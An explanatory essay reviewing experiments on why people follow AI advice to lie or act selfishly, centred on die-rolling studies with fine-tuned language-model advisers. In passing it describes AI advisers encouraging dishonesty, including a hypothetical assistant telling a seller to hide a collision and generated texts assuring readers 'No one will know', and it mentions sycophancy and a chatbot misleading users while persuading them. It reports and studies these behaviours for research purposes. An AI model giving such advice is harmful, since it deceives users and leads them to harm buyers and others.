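# Why people might accept unethical advice from an AI system

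## What it means to accept unethical advice from an AI, and how it is measured

When people ask an AI system for help with a decision, it sometimes recommends doing something wrong, and some people follow the advice. Psychologists and economists study this mostly through experiments in which an AI adviser, usually a program that writes text, recommends lying for money or some other act that most people would condemn. There are several rival explanations for why people follow such advice, most of them from older research on how people influence one another. It is still unclear how well these explanations apply to machines.

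An invented case helps to distinguish them. A woman is selling a used car that another driver hit two years ago. A garage repaired the damage, which no longer shows. She asks an AI assistant to help with the sale and mentions the collision. The assistant advises her to leave it out of the advert and not to bring it up with buyers. The car would sell for about £8,000 with a clean history, but perhaps £6,000 if she disclosed the collision. A buyer comes and does not ask about past damage, and she does not mention the collision.

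She may have kept quiet because she wanted the extra money all along and used the advice as an excuse. Psychologists call a reason that makes a tempting wrong act look acceptable a self-serving justification, or rationalisation. She may have felt less guilty because she thought the assistant, or the company behind it, would be held responsible for the omission. Her question may have revealed what she hoped to hear, and the assistant may have recommended it because of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users. She may have believed that the assistant knew better than she did what a seller owes a buyer. She may have treated it as being in charge of the sale and obeyed. Or she may have taken the advice as a sign that most private sellers keep quiet about old repairs.

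Her silence is consistent with all six explanations, and more than one may be true. To tell them apart, researchers need to first define exactly what she accepted, then run experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Advice, instruction and delegation

The seller received advice, meaning a recommendation she could ignore without penalty from the adviser. If she worked for a dealership where a software system scored her performance, and that system told her to keep quiet, she would be receiving an instruction. An instruction is a directive from someone or something that ranks above her in a hierarchy, and refusing this one could cost her a bonus. In the strict sense, obedience means following an instruction. She might still obey the assistant at home, but only if she mistakenly believed it ranked above her.

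In delegation, the AI carries out the act. The seller could let the assistant answer buyers' messages, tell it to get the best price, and never find out what it wrote about the collision. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delegation by paying participants according to the die rolls reported. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each outcome, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. These figures don't show how many people would follow bad advice, because someone who follows advice to lie still has to tell the lie herself, while participants using the dial never had to spell one out.

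Behavioural scientists distinguish four roles that an AI can play in human wrongdoing, and each could arise in the car sale. As a role model, it sets an example that the seller follows when she reads adverts written by other people's AI tools, notices that none mentions repairs, and copies them. As an adviser, it recommends that she leave out the repairs. As a partner, it works with her on a misleading advert, so that they share the work and perhaps the blame. As a delegate, it deceives buyers for her. Researchers usually group role models and advisers as influences on what people think is right, and partners and delegates as enablers, which let people pursue selfish aims they already have while feeling less guilt. This grouping may not fit all advice, because if the seller mainly wanted an excuse, her adviser acted as an enabler and did not change her moral views.

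### What counts as unethical, and what counts as accepting

Behavioural researchers commonly call an act unethical if it harms others and is either illegal or morally unacceptable to the wider community. In practice, the experiments cover four different things.

The most common unethical behaviour in these experiments is lying for money. Another is selfishness, where a participant divides a sum and keeps too much of it. Whether this is unethical is debatable, since a selfish division need not break any rule, but other people do treat it as an offence. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could give up their own money to punish real decision-makers, and they punished selfish choices far more than generous ones. A third kind is discrimination, for example when a supervisor, human or AI, tells the participant to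 cut an employee's pay more deeply because the employee is a single parent. The fourth is direct harm to others, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, where an experimenter ordered people to give what they believed were electric shocks. A finding about one of these need not hold for the others, since someone who would overstate a die roll for a pound may well refuse to cut a single parent's pay.

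"Accepting" advice is ambiguous too, because it can mean a change in judgement or in behaviour. The seller might come to think that silence is fine but still mention the collision when she meets the buyer, or she might keep quiet while still thinking it wrong. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* concerns only judgement. US residents read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five and then gave their own view, which tended to follow the advice. The dilemma was hypothetical, and participants neither gained nor lost anything by their answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can shift what people call right, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with money at stake.

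### The die-rolling task

Much of the research that measures acts uses a die-rolling task from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). Participants roll a die in private, report the number, and are paid according to their report. In the original version, a report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs and a 6 paid nothing. In most later versions, a 6 pays the most. The experimenter never sees the roll, so no single report proves a lie.

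Researchers can detect lying from the average of a large group's reports. Honest reports of a fair die average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5. The standard error, the typical distance by which luck alone moves a group's average, is about 0.12 for 200 honest rolls. If 200 people report an average of 4.0, which is about four standard errors too high, some of them almost certainly lied. The experiments need large groups because with ten people the standard error is 0.54, and an average of 4.0 would be unremarkable.

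The spread of reports also gives a rough estimate of how many people are honest. If nobody lies to earn less, everyone who reports the worst-paying number really rolled it. Honest people roll that number one time in six, so the share of honest people is six times the share of such reports. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 39 per cent of participants were honest, which corresponds to about 6.5 per cent reporting the number that paid nothing. About a fifth lied to get the highest payoff. Others claimed a better-paying number than they had rolled but not the best-paying one, apparently to keep a favourable view of themselves.

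People lie in this task even without an adviser, though less than one might expect. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. On a die where 6 pays the most, that would put the average report near 4.1.

Behaviour in the task correlates with cheating outside the laboratory, which is some evidence that it is a good stand-in for the car sale. But the money in the task usually comes from the experimenter, whereas the seller's silence could cost a particular buyer £2,000. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found slightly less lying when another participant bore the loss, while Abeler and colleagues report very similar behaviour in studies where another participant paid, of which there were nearly a dozen.

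### Weight of advice

Where people give a number before and after receiving advice, researchers can measure how far each person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advised answer − first answer)

Suppose the seller first plans to disclose the collision and ask £6,000. The assistant advises her to say nothing about it and ask £8,000. She decides to play the collision down and ask £6,500. Her weight of advice is (6,500 − 6,000) / (8,000 − 6,000) = 0.25, meaning that she moved a quarter of the way from her original price to the advised one. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it in full.

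*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes some limitations of this measure. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if she overshoots it, and becomes unstable when the advice is close to her first answer. If she had started at £7,900 and ended at £8,200, her weight on the advice would be 3, even though she moved by only £300.

An average can also mislead by combining people who ignore the advice with people who follow it substantially. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after an AI recommendation. The mean weight they gave the recommendation was 0.41, close to what experiments on numerical advice generally find. But 77 participants did not revise at all, and the mean among those who did was 0.51.

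A deeper difficulty is that the number is harder to interpret when the advice is unethical. Researchers often treat it as a measure of trust. If people average their own estimate with the adviser's according to how precise they think each one is, then a weight w implies that they consider the adviser w / (1 − w) times as precise as themselves. The seller's 0.25 would mean that she considers the assistant's estimate a third as precise as her own. This interpretation assumes that she wants to get the price right. She may instead have moved by £500 because she wanted the money, and the weight would then reflect temptation rather than trust.

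### Why the comparison groups matter

Some people lie about their die rolls without any advice, so a group advised to lie will report an average above 3.5, the expected average for honest reports, even if the advice has no effect. Only the difference between this group and a similar group without advice can be attributed to the advice. If the advised group averages 4.5 and the other group 4.1, that difference is 0.4, although the advised group is a full point above the honest average. Comparing advice to lie with advice to be honest doesn't isolate the effect of either, because a gap between those two groups could mean that the first kind of advice increases lying, that the second reduces it, or both.

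*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a study would miss without a group that receives no advice. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human adviser and its advice as far more convincing, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after the human and £30.40 without advice, differences that chance could easily produce. Ratings of advice are evidently a poor substitute for measuring its effect on behaviour.

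The result does not show that selfish advice fails. Advisers of both kinds who named a sum suggested donating about £36 on average, which is hardly selfish. The evidence that the chatbot made no difference is also weak, because the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

Researchers include a group with a human adviser to test whether it matters that the adviser is an AI. If people lie just as much after the same advice from a person, the advice explains the lying, and no theory specific to machines is needed. But this comparison mixes the effect of the advice's wording with the effect of knowing where it came from. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, separated the two by using both AI-generated and human-written texts and telling only some participants which kind they were reading, a step known as source disclosure. Participants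 also have to believe what the experimenter tells them. In the donation study, only 64 per cent of those who chatted with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the main result held when Maier and colleagues analysed only the participants who believed what they had been told.

### Measuring a cause and manipulating it

Comparison groups can show that advice changes behaviour, but not why. To explore why, researchers can ask participants. After the die roll, Leib and colleagues had participants rate how common, appropriate and justifiable it is to report a higher number than one rolled, how they shared responsibility with the adviser, and how guilty they felt. Such answers are useful, but they are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

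A seller who has just deceived a buyer has every reason to decide afterwards that everyone does it, so the belief that deception is common may result from the act rather than cause it. The two may also have a common source, because a person with lax standards may both lie readily and think lying normal. People may not know what influenced them. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the research on the one-for-five dilemma suggests that ChatGPT can influence users' moral thinking without their being aware of it. In the die-rolling task, the experimenter also cannot identify the liars and question them.

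The alternative is to change the supposed cause for a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether their behaviour differs from that of the rest. The two methods can give different results. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants who thought over-reporting was common also tended to report higher numbers, which seems to support the idea that people copy others. Abeler and colleagues manipulated that belief by having two groups read about a similar experiment and imagine different possible outcomes. This shifted what participants expected of others by more than 20 percentage points, but their reports did not rise with the expectation. No adviser took part in this experiment, so it does not settle how AI advice works, but it shows that a belief can accompany lying without causing it.

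An experimental manipulation can change two possible causes at once. If the seller learns that a panel of ethicists trained her assistant, she may trust its moral judgement more, but she also has a better excuse for following its advice. If she then keeps quiet, either could be the reason. To separate the two, an experimenter would need sellers who hear the same thing about the assistant but gain nothing by keeping quiet, for instance because the buyer has already agreed to a fixed price.

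## The main experiment: advice to lie for money

*Corrupted by Algorithms?*, by Leib and colleagues in the Economic Journal, provides the most direct evidence that AI advice makes people lie. The researchers paid one set of people to write advice about the die-rolling task, trained a language model to write similar advice, and showed the texts to other people who were about to do the task. Participants who read advice to lie reported higher rolls than those who read no advice. It made no detectable difference whether a person or the model had written the advice, or whether participants knew which.

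### Where the advice came from

The advisers were 367 people hired through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Each wrote at least 50 words of advice for someone who would later do the task. Some advisers stood to earn £3 if their reader reported the roll honestly, others if their reader reported a six. Judging by the instructions reproduced in Leib and colleagues' preprint, nobody told the advisers which behaviour to recommend, so the researchers relied on the payment alone to influence the advice. Advisers could not mention this payment to the reader. They also could not use numbers, because a model trained on their texts might have inserted random numbers into its own.

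The model was GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The researchers trained it further on the human advice, separately on advice to be honest and on advice to lie, and had it generate 302 texts.

Human and AI texts then went through the same screening. The researchers dropped texts over 100 words and took a random sample of the rest. Two coders who did not know the experimental conditions checked whether each sampled text was coherent, gave clear advice and followed the writing rules. They also judged which behaviour it encouraged. The pass rate was 79 per cent for AI texts, 57 per cent for human texts promoting honesty and 65 per cent for human texts promoting lies. The researchers then randomly selected 80 texts that had passed and had an adequate grammar score, 20 for each combination of writer and message.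 Screening them the same way makes the AI and human texts comparable, but it also means that people had filtered the AI's output before any participant saw it.

Much of the advice to lie went beyond a recommendation. Several of the AI texts assure the reader that nobody will see the real number, that it is only a game, or that nobody gets hurt. One promises that "No one will know, and you'll get a higher reward." Some of the human texts make similar points. If participants lied more after reading this, the cause could be the recommendation or the reminder that they could not be caught. Some evidence suggests that the reasons matter little. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed moral advice no more readily when it came with an argument. But they studied judgements about a moral dilemma, where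 participants had no reason to worry about being caught.

### What participants reported

The 1,817 participants first read the rules of the task and answered questions to check that they understood them. Most then read one advice text. Participants rolled a die at home, or used Google's virtual one, and typed in the result. Each reported point was worth 50p, from £0.50 for a 1 to £3 for a 6, but the researchers paid this bonus only to a randomly chosen 10 per cent of participants. Everyone received a fixed £1.20.

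Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups of roughly 200 people each. One group read no advice. The other eight covered every combination of message (be honest or lie), writer (AI or human) and whether participants were told who the writer was. Those who weren't told who the writer was learned only that there was a 50 per cent chance of either. The average reports were as follows.

| Advice | AI, source not disclosed | Human, source not disclosed | AI, source disclosed | Human, source disclosed |
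|---|---|---|---|---|
| To lie | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| To be honest | 4.01 | 3.93 | 4.07 | 3.88 |

Without advice the average was 3.99. (The preprint gives slightly lower figures, such as 3.98 without advice and 4.59 after undisclosed AI advice to lie, apparently because it cuts off decimals where the journal rounds them.)

The average report in each of the nine groups was well above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so people lied in all of them. Undisclosed AI advice to lie raised the average by 0.61 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.89), a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Human advice to lie raised it by almost the same amount.

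If everyone had reported a six, the average would have been 2.5 points above the honest level. Participants without advice took about 20 per cent of that possible gain, slightly less than the quarter that Abeler and colleagues' pooled studies would suggest. Participants who read the AI's advice to lie took about 44 per cent, so the advice roughly doubled the amount of lying, though they still took less than half of the possible gain.

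### How many people claimed a false six

The averages do not show how many people lied, but the number of sixes gives a clue. Let x be the share of people who did not roll a six but reported one anyway. One person in six should roll a six. If all of those people report it, then

share reporting a six = 1/6 + (5/6) × x

Without advice, 20.66 per cent of participants reported a six. The share of those who rolled something lower but claimed a six is therefore x = (0.2066 − 0.1667) / 0.8333, or about 5 per cent. After undisclosed AI advice to lie, 32.44 per cent reported a six, which raises x to about 19 per cent.

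The estimate assumes that nobody who rolled a six reported a lower number. This is plausible, as a six pays the most, but a few people might have done so to avoid looking like liars, in which case the true shares of false sixes would be higher. With groups of this size, luck with the dice could also easily put each figure off by about seven percentage points in either direction.

False sixes account for only part of the lying. Rolls other than six average 3, so a false six adds about three points to a report on average. In the group with AI advice to lie, false sixes would explain about 0.47 of the 1.10 points by which the average report exceeded 3.5. Most of the rest presumably came from people who reported a low roll as a 4 or a 5.

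After human advice to lie, 38.92 per cent reported a six, which puts x at 27 per cent, although the average report was the same as after AI advice. Participants may have reported more sixes after human advice because they followed the details of what they read. Nearly all the human advisers, who earned their bonus only if the reader reported a six, recommended the highest number. Several of the AI texts recommended only a higher number than the real one, and one suggested adding "a few points". But the difference in sixes is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

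### Disclosing that the adviser is an AI

Governments and researchers often propose requiring AI systems to identify themselves, partly in the hope that people will then be more careful. In this experiment, disclosure had no measurable effect. Reports after AI advice to lie averaged 4.62 when participants knew that an AI had written the advice and 4.60 when they did not. The disclosure was a fairly thorough explanation that the algorithm had learned from more than 500 million pages of English text, predicted the next word much as a phone keyboard does, and had received extra training on advice from other participants.

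Participants could not tell whether an AI or a person had written their text. After the task, those in the undisclosed groups guessed the source, and 20 of them could win £1 for a correct guess. Of 803 people, 401 were right, which is no better than chance. Leib and colleagues report in the online appendix that people guessed "AI" about 57 per cent of the time, whether the text was by the AI or by a person.

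This result is limited because people in the undisclosed groups already knew there was an even chance that their adviser was an AI. The researchers told them so because they thought participants would otherwise assume that a person had written the advice. The experiment therefore compares knowing the source of the advice with being unsure of it. It does not show how someone would react if they mistook an AI's advice for a friend's and then found out the truth. The data make it unlikely that disclosure removes most of the effect of the advice, but the confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.25 points, about 40 per cent of that effect.

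### Advice to be honest

Advice to be honest did not reduce lying. Participants who read the AI's honest advice without knowing its source reported 4.01 on average, compared with 3.99 for those who read no advice. Leib and colleagues conclude that people willingly take an AI's advice when it fits what they already want, as theories of self-serving justification predict.

There are more mundane explanations, however. Everyone had already been instructed to report their roll accurately, so advice to be honest added little. Some of the advice was also easy to dismiss. Anyone who had just read that the roll was private had reason to doubt the warning in one AI text that "the computer can see everything".

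Advice to be honest also had less room to change the average. It could have lowered the average by only half a point before everyone was honest, while advice to lie could have raised it by two points, from 3.99 to 6. The average across all four groups given honest advice was 3.97, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the advice might have eliminated up to about half of the lying. The results suggest that advice to lie had a larger effect than advice to be honest, but they don't settle whether advice to be honest has any effect.

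### Norms, justifiability and responsibility

After the roll, participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 that covered four possible reasons why the advice worked. They rated how common they thought over-reporting was, which measures the descriptive norm (a belief about what most people do), and how appropriate they thought it was, which measures the injunctive norm (a belief about what most people approve of). They also rated how justifiable they found it. Those who had read advice also rated how responsibility was divided, from 0 if they were fully responsible to 100 if the adviser was.

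The following averages come from the group without advice and the two groups that read AI texts without knowing the source.

| Question | No advice | AI advice to be honest | AI advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reporting is common | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Over-reporting is appropriate | 25 | 22 | 34 |
| Over-reporting is justifiable | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| The adviser is responsible | not asked | 24 | 26 |

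People who received advice to lie rated lying as more common, more appropriate and more justifiable than people who received no advice. Advice to be honest did not detectably change these ratings. Even after advice to lie, the average participant rated lying well below the midpoint for appropriateness and justifiability, and much higher for how common it is.

The article compares the other three answers by type of advice, but not the answers about responsibility. The online appendix makes that comparison for the undisclosed groups, and the small gap between 24 and 26 is well within what chance would produce. People who had read advice to lie kept about three-quarters of the responsibility for themselves, as did people who had read advice to be honest. But these averages include everyone who reported honestly, so they could hide a shift among the liars.

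None of the four answers depended on whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Among participants who knew the source, for instance, the average responsibility rating was 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one. This fits the finding that both kinds of advice had the same effect on reports, but it doesn't show whether any of the four produced that effect.

A regression estimates how reports vary with several factors at once. Before the four answers are included, AI advice to lie is associated with reports 0.590 points higher than AI advice to be honest. Including them reduces the difference to 0.396. Of the four, only the descriptive norm and justifiability are significantly related to reports. Each extra point on the justifiability scale is associated with a report 0.008 points higher, and people who read the AI's advice to lie scored almost 13 points higher on that scale than people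 who read its advice to be honest. This accounts for about 0.10 of the drop. The descriptive norm accounts for roughly another 0.07, and shared responsibility for essentially none.

Participants gave these ratings after the roll, so the ratings may be excuses they made up afterwards. The regression would look the same if they were, so it can't establish that a third of the effect works by making lying seem more common and more justifiable. Leib and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to draw causal conclusions from the answers. The regression also can't establish that the remaining two-thirds has some other cause, because a single question measures a belief crudely, which tends to make the regression understate the belief's role.

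Participants also rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 8 without advice, 4 after advice to be honest and 11 after advice to lie. The increase after advice to lie was not quite statistically significant and may simply reflect the larger number of liars in those groups, but it doesn't support the idea that the advice left people with a clear conscience overall.

### What the result may not generalise to

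The stakes were small. Someone who rolled a 1 and reported a 6 stood to gain £2.50 but had only a one in ten chance of being paid, so the lie was worth 25p on average. The lie also had no obvious victim, since participants were told that the money came from the researchers' budget. The car seller has a far stronger temptation to lie and a far better reason not to, and the experiment can't show how people would weigh the two.

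Participants had not asked for the advice and could not reply to it. Earlier research suggests that people are particularly reluctant to take unsolicited advice. If so, the experiment would underestimate the advice's effect on people who choose to consult a chatbot. But the researchers introduced each text with the words "To help you with your decision". Some participants may have inferred that the researchers did not mind if they lied, which would have made the advice more effective than the same words from a chatbot used at home.

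The advisers' payment mattered less than one might suspect. Four additional groups, totaling 793 people, read texts based on advice from people who earned exactly what their reader earned. These advisers profited from any increase in the report, and the researchers kept their advice whether or not it was honest. Only 11 of the 20 AI texts and 16 of the 20 human texts encouraged lying, but average reports were still between 4.25 and 4.57. The group that knew its advice came from an AI averaged 4.56, while the group that read the same texts without knowing averaged 4.25. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 25, so it is weak evidence that disclosure increased lying, and it gives no reason to think disclosure reduces it.

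GPT-J is also a very old model. Each participant who received its advice read one short, fixed text, and the model could not respond to their doubts. Current chatbots can, and they may be much more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, even when it argued for a wrong answer, though its advantage shrank over repeated interactions. But the quiz-takers wanted the right answer, and Claude misled them about the facts. Someone tempted to lie about a die roll already knows the facts, so a more persuasive chatbot would not necessarily lead to more lying.

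### The 2021 version and later studies

Leib, Köbis and colleagues had run a similar experiment with an even older model, GPT-2, in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021). They trained it on texts from 395 human advisers and tested the advice on 1,572 people. The main difference was the task, which participants did in pairs. The first player rolled a die and reported the number. The second player saw this report, then rolled and reported a number too. Both earned money only if their reports matched, and higher matches paid more. Only the first player read the advice.

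First players reported 4.22 on average without advice, 4.22 after AI advice to be honest and 4.99 after AI advice to lie. The last figure is 18 per cent higher than the average without advice, close to the 15 per cent increase in the later experiment. Again, human advice had the same effect, and disclosure made no significant difference.

In the paired game, however, a high report also raises what a partner can earn, so a liar could claim to be helping someone else. The later experiment had no partner, and reports were lower overall, but the advice had a similar effect, so a wish to help a partner cannot be the whole explanation. The 2021 paper also suggested that AI advisers can serve as scapegoats, though it reported no measure of responsibility. The researchers measured it in the later experiment and found no sign that people who read advice to lie blamed the adviser more.

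The basic finding has held up with two models and two tasks, but only in experiments by the same team. An outside group, Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), reran the analysis on the original data in *Replication Report* and obtained the same main results, which also held up under different choices of method. This makes a statistical error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way.

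As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the test of advice to lie with a current chatbot. Some of the same researchers have since studied a different behaviour, the choice between a selfish and a generous option, in the Leib and colleagues study of punishment. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did use a current model, ChatGPT-5.5, but nobody had told it to recommend selfishness. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts.

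Newer work also casts some doubt on whether human and AI advice are always equally effective. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared the two in economic games where people can cooperate or share. An earlier version, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), reports that people cooperated and gave more after human advice, and were willing to pay more for it. These results need not contradict those of Leib and colleagues, who screened their texts to make human and AI advice comparable. Babin and Chauhan found that their human advisers appealed more to norms, while the AI's advice dealt more with risk and strategy. This difference in content could explain why people shared more after human advice.

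## Advice as an excuse for what people already want to do

Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie can act as a "welcomed justification". On this view, their participants already wanted the extra money, and the advice let them take it without feeling like liars. The car seller may have used her assistant's advice in the same way.

### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People want the gain that a wrong act would bring.
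2. They also want to think of themselves as honest.
3. A plausible reason for the act lowers its cost to their self-image.
4. Advice to commit the act supplies such a reason.
5. Advice from an AI does so as well as advice from a person.

If all five are true, some people who would otherwise have stayed honest will lie when an AI advises it. A simple inequality shows which people. Someone commits the act if

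G > (1 − a) × C

where G is the gain, C is the sum of money whose loss would hurt as much as the damage to the person's self-image, and a is the share of that damage that the excuse removes.

The seller gains £2,000 by keeping quiet about the collision. If feeling dishonest would be as bad for her as losing £2,500, she discloses it. If the assistant's advice reduces that feeling by 40 per cent, it is only as bad as losing £1,500, and she keeps quiet. A seller for whom it would be as bad as losing £500 would have kept quiet anyway, and one for whom it would be as bad as losing £10,000 would disclose the collision regardless of the advice. The excuse changes the behaviour only of sellers who are tempted but torn, for whom feeling dishonest would be as bad as losing between £2,000 and about £3,300.

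An excuse of this kind makes the act itself look acceptable, whereas someone who blames the adviser can still think the act was wrong.

The idea that people need a plausible reason comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 article *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Motivated reasoning is thinking biased by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. The seller can't easily persuade herself that the collision never happened, but she might persuade herself that a repaired dent is none of the buyer's business, especially if her assistant has just told her so.

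### The wish to think of oneself as honest

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat for gain only as far as they can still think well of themselves, a theory they called self-concept maintenance. This would explain why many people who lie about a die roll don't claim the highest number.

The theory also predicts that people will cheat less after a reminder of their moral standards. In the best-known test, participants had four minutes to search 20 grids for numbers that add up to exactly 10. Two people, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Beforehand, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. Participants who kept their answer sheets, and so could exaggerate, claimed 4.22 grids after listing books but only 2.77 after recalling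 the Commandments. Those who handed in their sheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they wrote, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). Their main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of those laboratories. Participants who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids after recalling the Ten Commandments than after listing books (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), whereas the original experiment found 1.45 fewer.

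The replication also found little cheating even without a moral reminder. Among participants who had listed books, those who could exaggerate claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. In the original study, the difference was 1.16. A reminder can't reduce cheating that hardly occurs, so the replication is weak evidence about how reminders affect people who do cheat. But this procedure was supposed to produce cheating, and Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved the new protocol. When Verschuere and colleagues scored the answer sheets as the original study had, they found a gap of 0.56 grids after the book task and 0.83 after the Commandments, whereas the theory predicts a smaller gap after the Commandments.

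This failure doesn't undermine the premise that people want to think of themselves as honest, because the premise doesn't depend on reminders. The main evidence for it is that people in the pooled die-rolling studies gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. But participants may also have wanted to look honest to the experimenter, who still sees their report. The difference matters for AI advice because a private conversation with a chatbot might ease a person's conscience but can't improve a stranger's opinion of them.

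### Extra rolls of the die

*Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a flimsy reason is enough to increase lying. Participants, about 60 in each group, rolled a die under a cup and earned more for reporting higher numbers. One group rolled once. The other rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was sound, but had to report only the first roll. Someone who rolled a 2, a 5 and a 3 could lie about the first roll by reporting the 5, a number they had really seen.

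People who rolled once reported numbers that looked honest. Those who rolled three times reported numbers that looked like the highest of three rolls, which would average

6 − (1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ + 5³) / 6³ = 4.96

People in most die-rolling studies lie somewhat without any special excuse, so the honest-looking reports after a single roll are unusual. If the single-roll group happened to be more honest than usual, the effect of the extra rolls would look larger than it is.

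A follow-up, *What Provides Justification for Cheating* (Bassarak, Leib and colleagues, 2017), gives only partial support. In the study, 181 German students reported the first of three die rolls for a payment of between €1 and €6. Some made all three rolls themselves, while others made the first and then saw two made by another participant. Average reports ranged from 4.23 to 4.43 across the groups, with no significant differences. Bassarak and colleagues conclude that seeing a better number is enough to justify a lie, even if someone else rolled it.

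But nobody in this study rolled only once, so it can't show that the extra rolls increased lying. The averages are not far above the 4.1 or so that the pooled studies would lead one to expect. They are also at least 2.5 standard errors below 4.96, so the students can't all have been reporting their highest roll. And if a high later roll served as an excuse, students who said they had seen one should have claimed higher first rolls, which they did not. (They may have misreported the later rolls too, which would blur the pattern.)

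The pooled studies by Abeler and colleagues provide better support. According to Bassarak and colleagues, people in those studies whom the experimenter told to test the die first cheated more than people who weren't told to. Shalvi and two other colleagues reported in 2012 that time pressure also makes people cheat more, based on two experiments with 72 participants each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports a repeat of one of those experiments with 428 people, which found no such increase. That result doesn't bear directly on excuses, but it is a reason to be cautious about small experiments on dishonesty.

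### Moral wiggle room

The evidence is stronger for a different excuse, not knowing whom one's choice will hurt. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) used the term "moral wiggle room" for situations that let people act selfishly while leaving the link between their choice and its consequences uncertain. In both versions of the paper's experiment, one person, the decider, chose between two options that also determined what a stranger earned.

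| Option | Conflicting interests: decider / stranger | Shared interests: decider / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When deciders knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other deciders knew only that there was an even chance of such a conflict, and could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) recounts that 44 per cent did not click, and most of these took the $6. Among all deciders in this group whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 37 per cent chose B.

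*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) ruled out the possibility that people stayed ignorant merely to avoid an extra click. Deciders had to open one of two folders, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, but fair choices still fell from 78 to 22 per cent. These percentages are very rough because the experiment had only 54 participants, half of them deciders. Most of the few deciders who learned that their interests conflicted with the stranger's also chose selfishly. Larson and Capra suggest that these people felt less guilty because the stranger could not tell whether they had looked.

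The general finding has held up, but the effect is smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it, compared with a fall of 37 points in the original experiment. Vu and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with people seeking excuses to protect their self-image. Spiekermann describes another interpretation, that some people sincerely believe fairness demands less of them when the consequences are uncertain. They would then be following a lenient rule rather than fooling themselves.

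These experiments are good evidence that having a reason makes selfishness easier. But they involve uncertainty about facts, whereas the seller knows that her car was in a collision, and the die-roller knows what the die showed. Advice can only suggest to them that the rule is laxer than they thought. Spiekermann distinguishes wiggle room about facts from wiggle room about rules, and cites an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez as evidence of the second kind. One player proposed how to split $10 with another, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The coin toss favoured the proposer on average, and about 81 per cent of proposers called it fair, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. People evidently find a rule more convincing when they gain from it, and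 advice to lie would need to rely on this tendency.

### Predictions about AI advice

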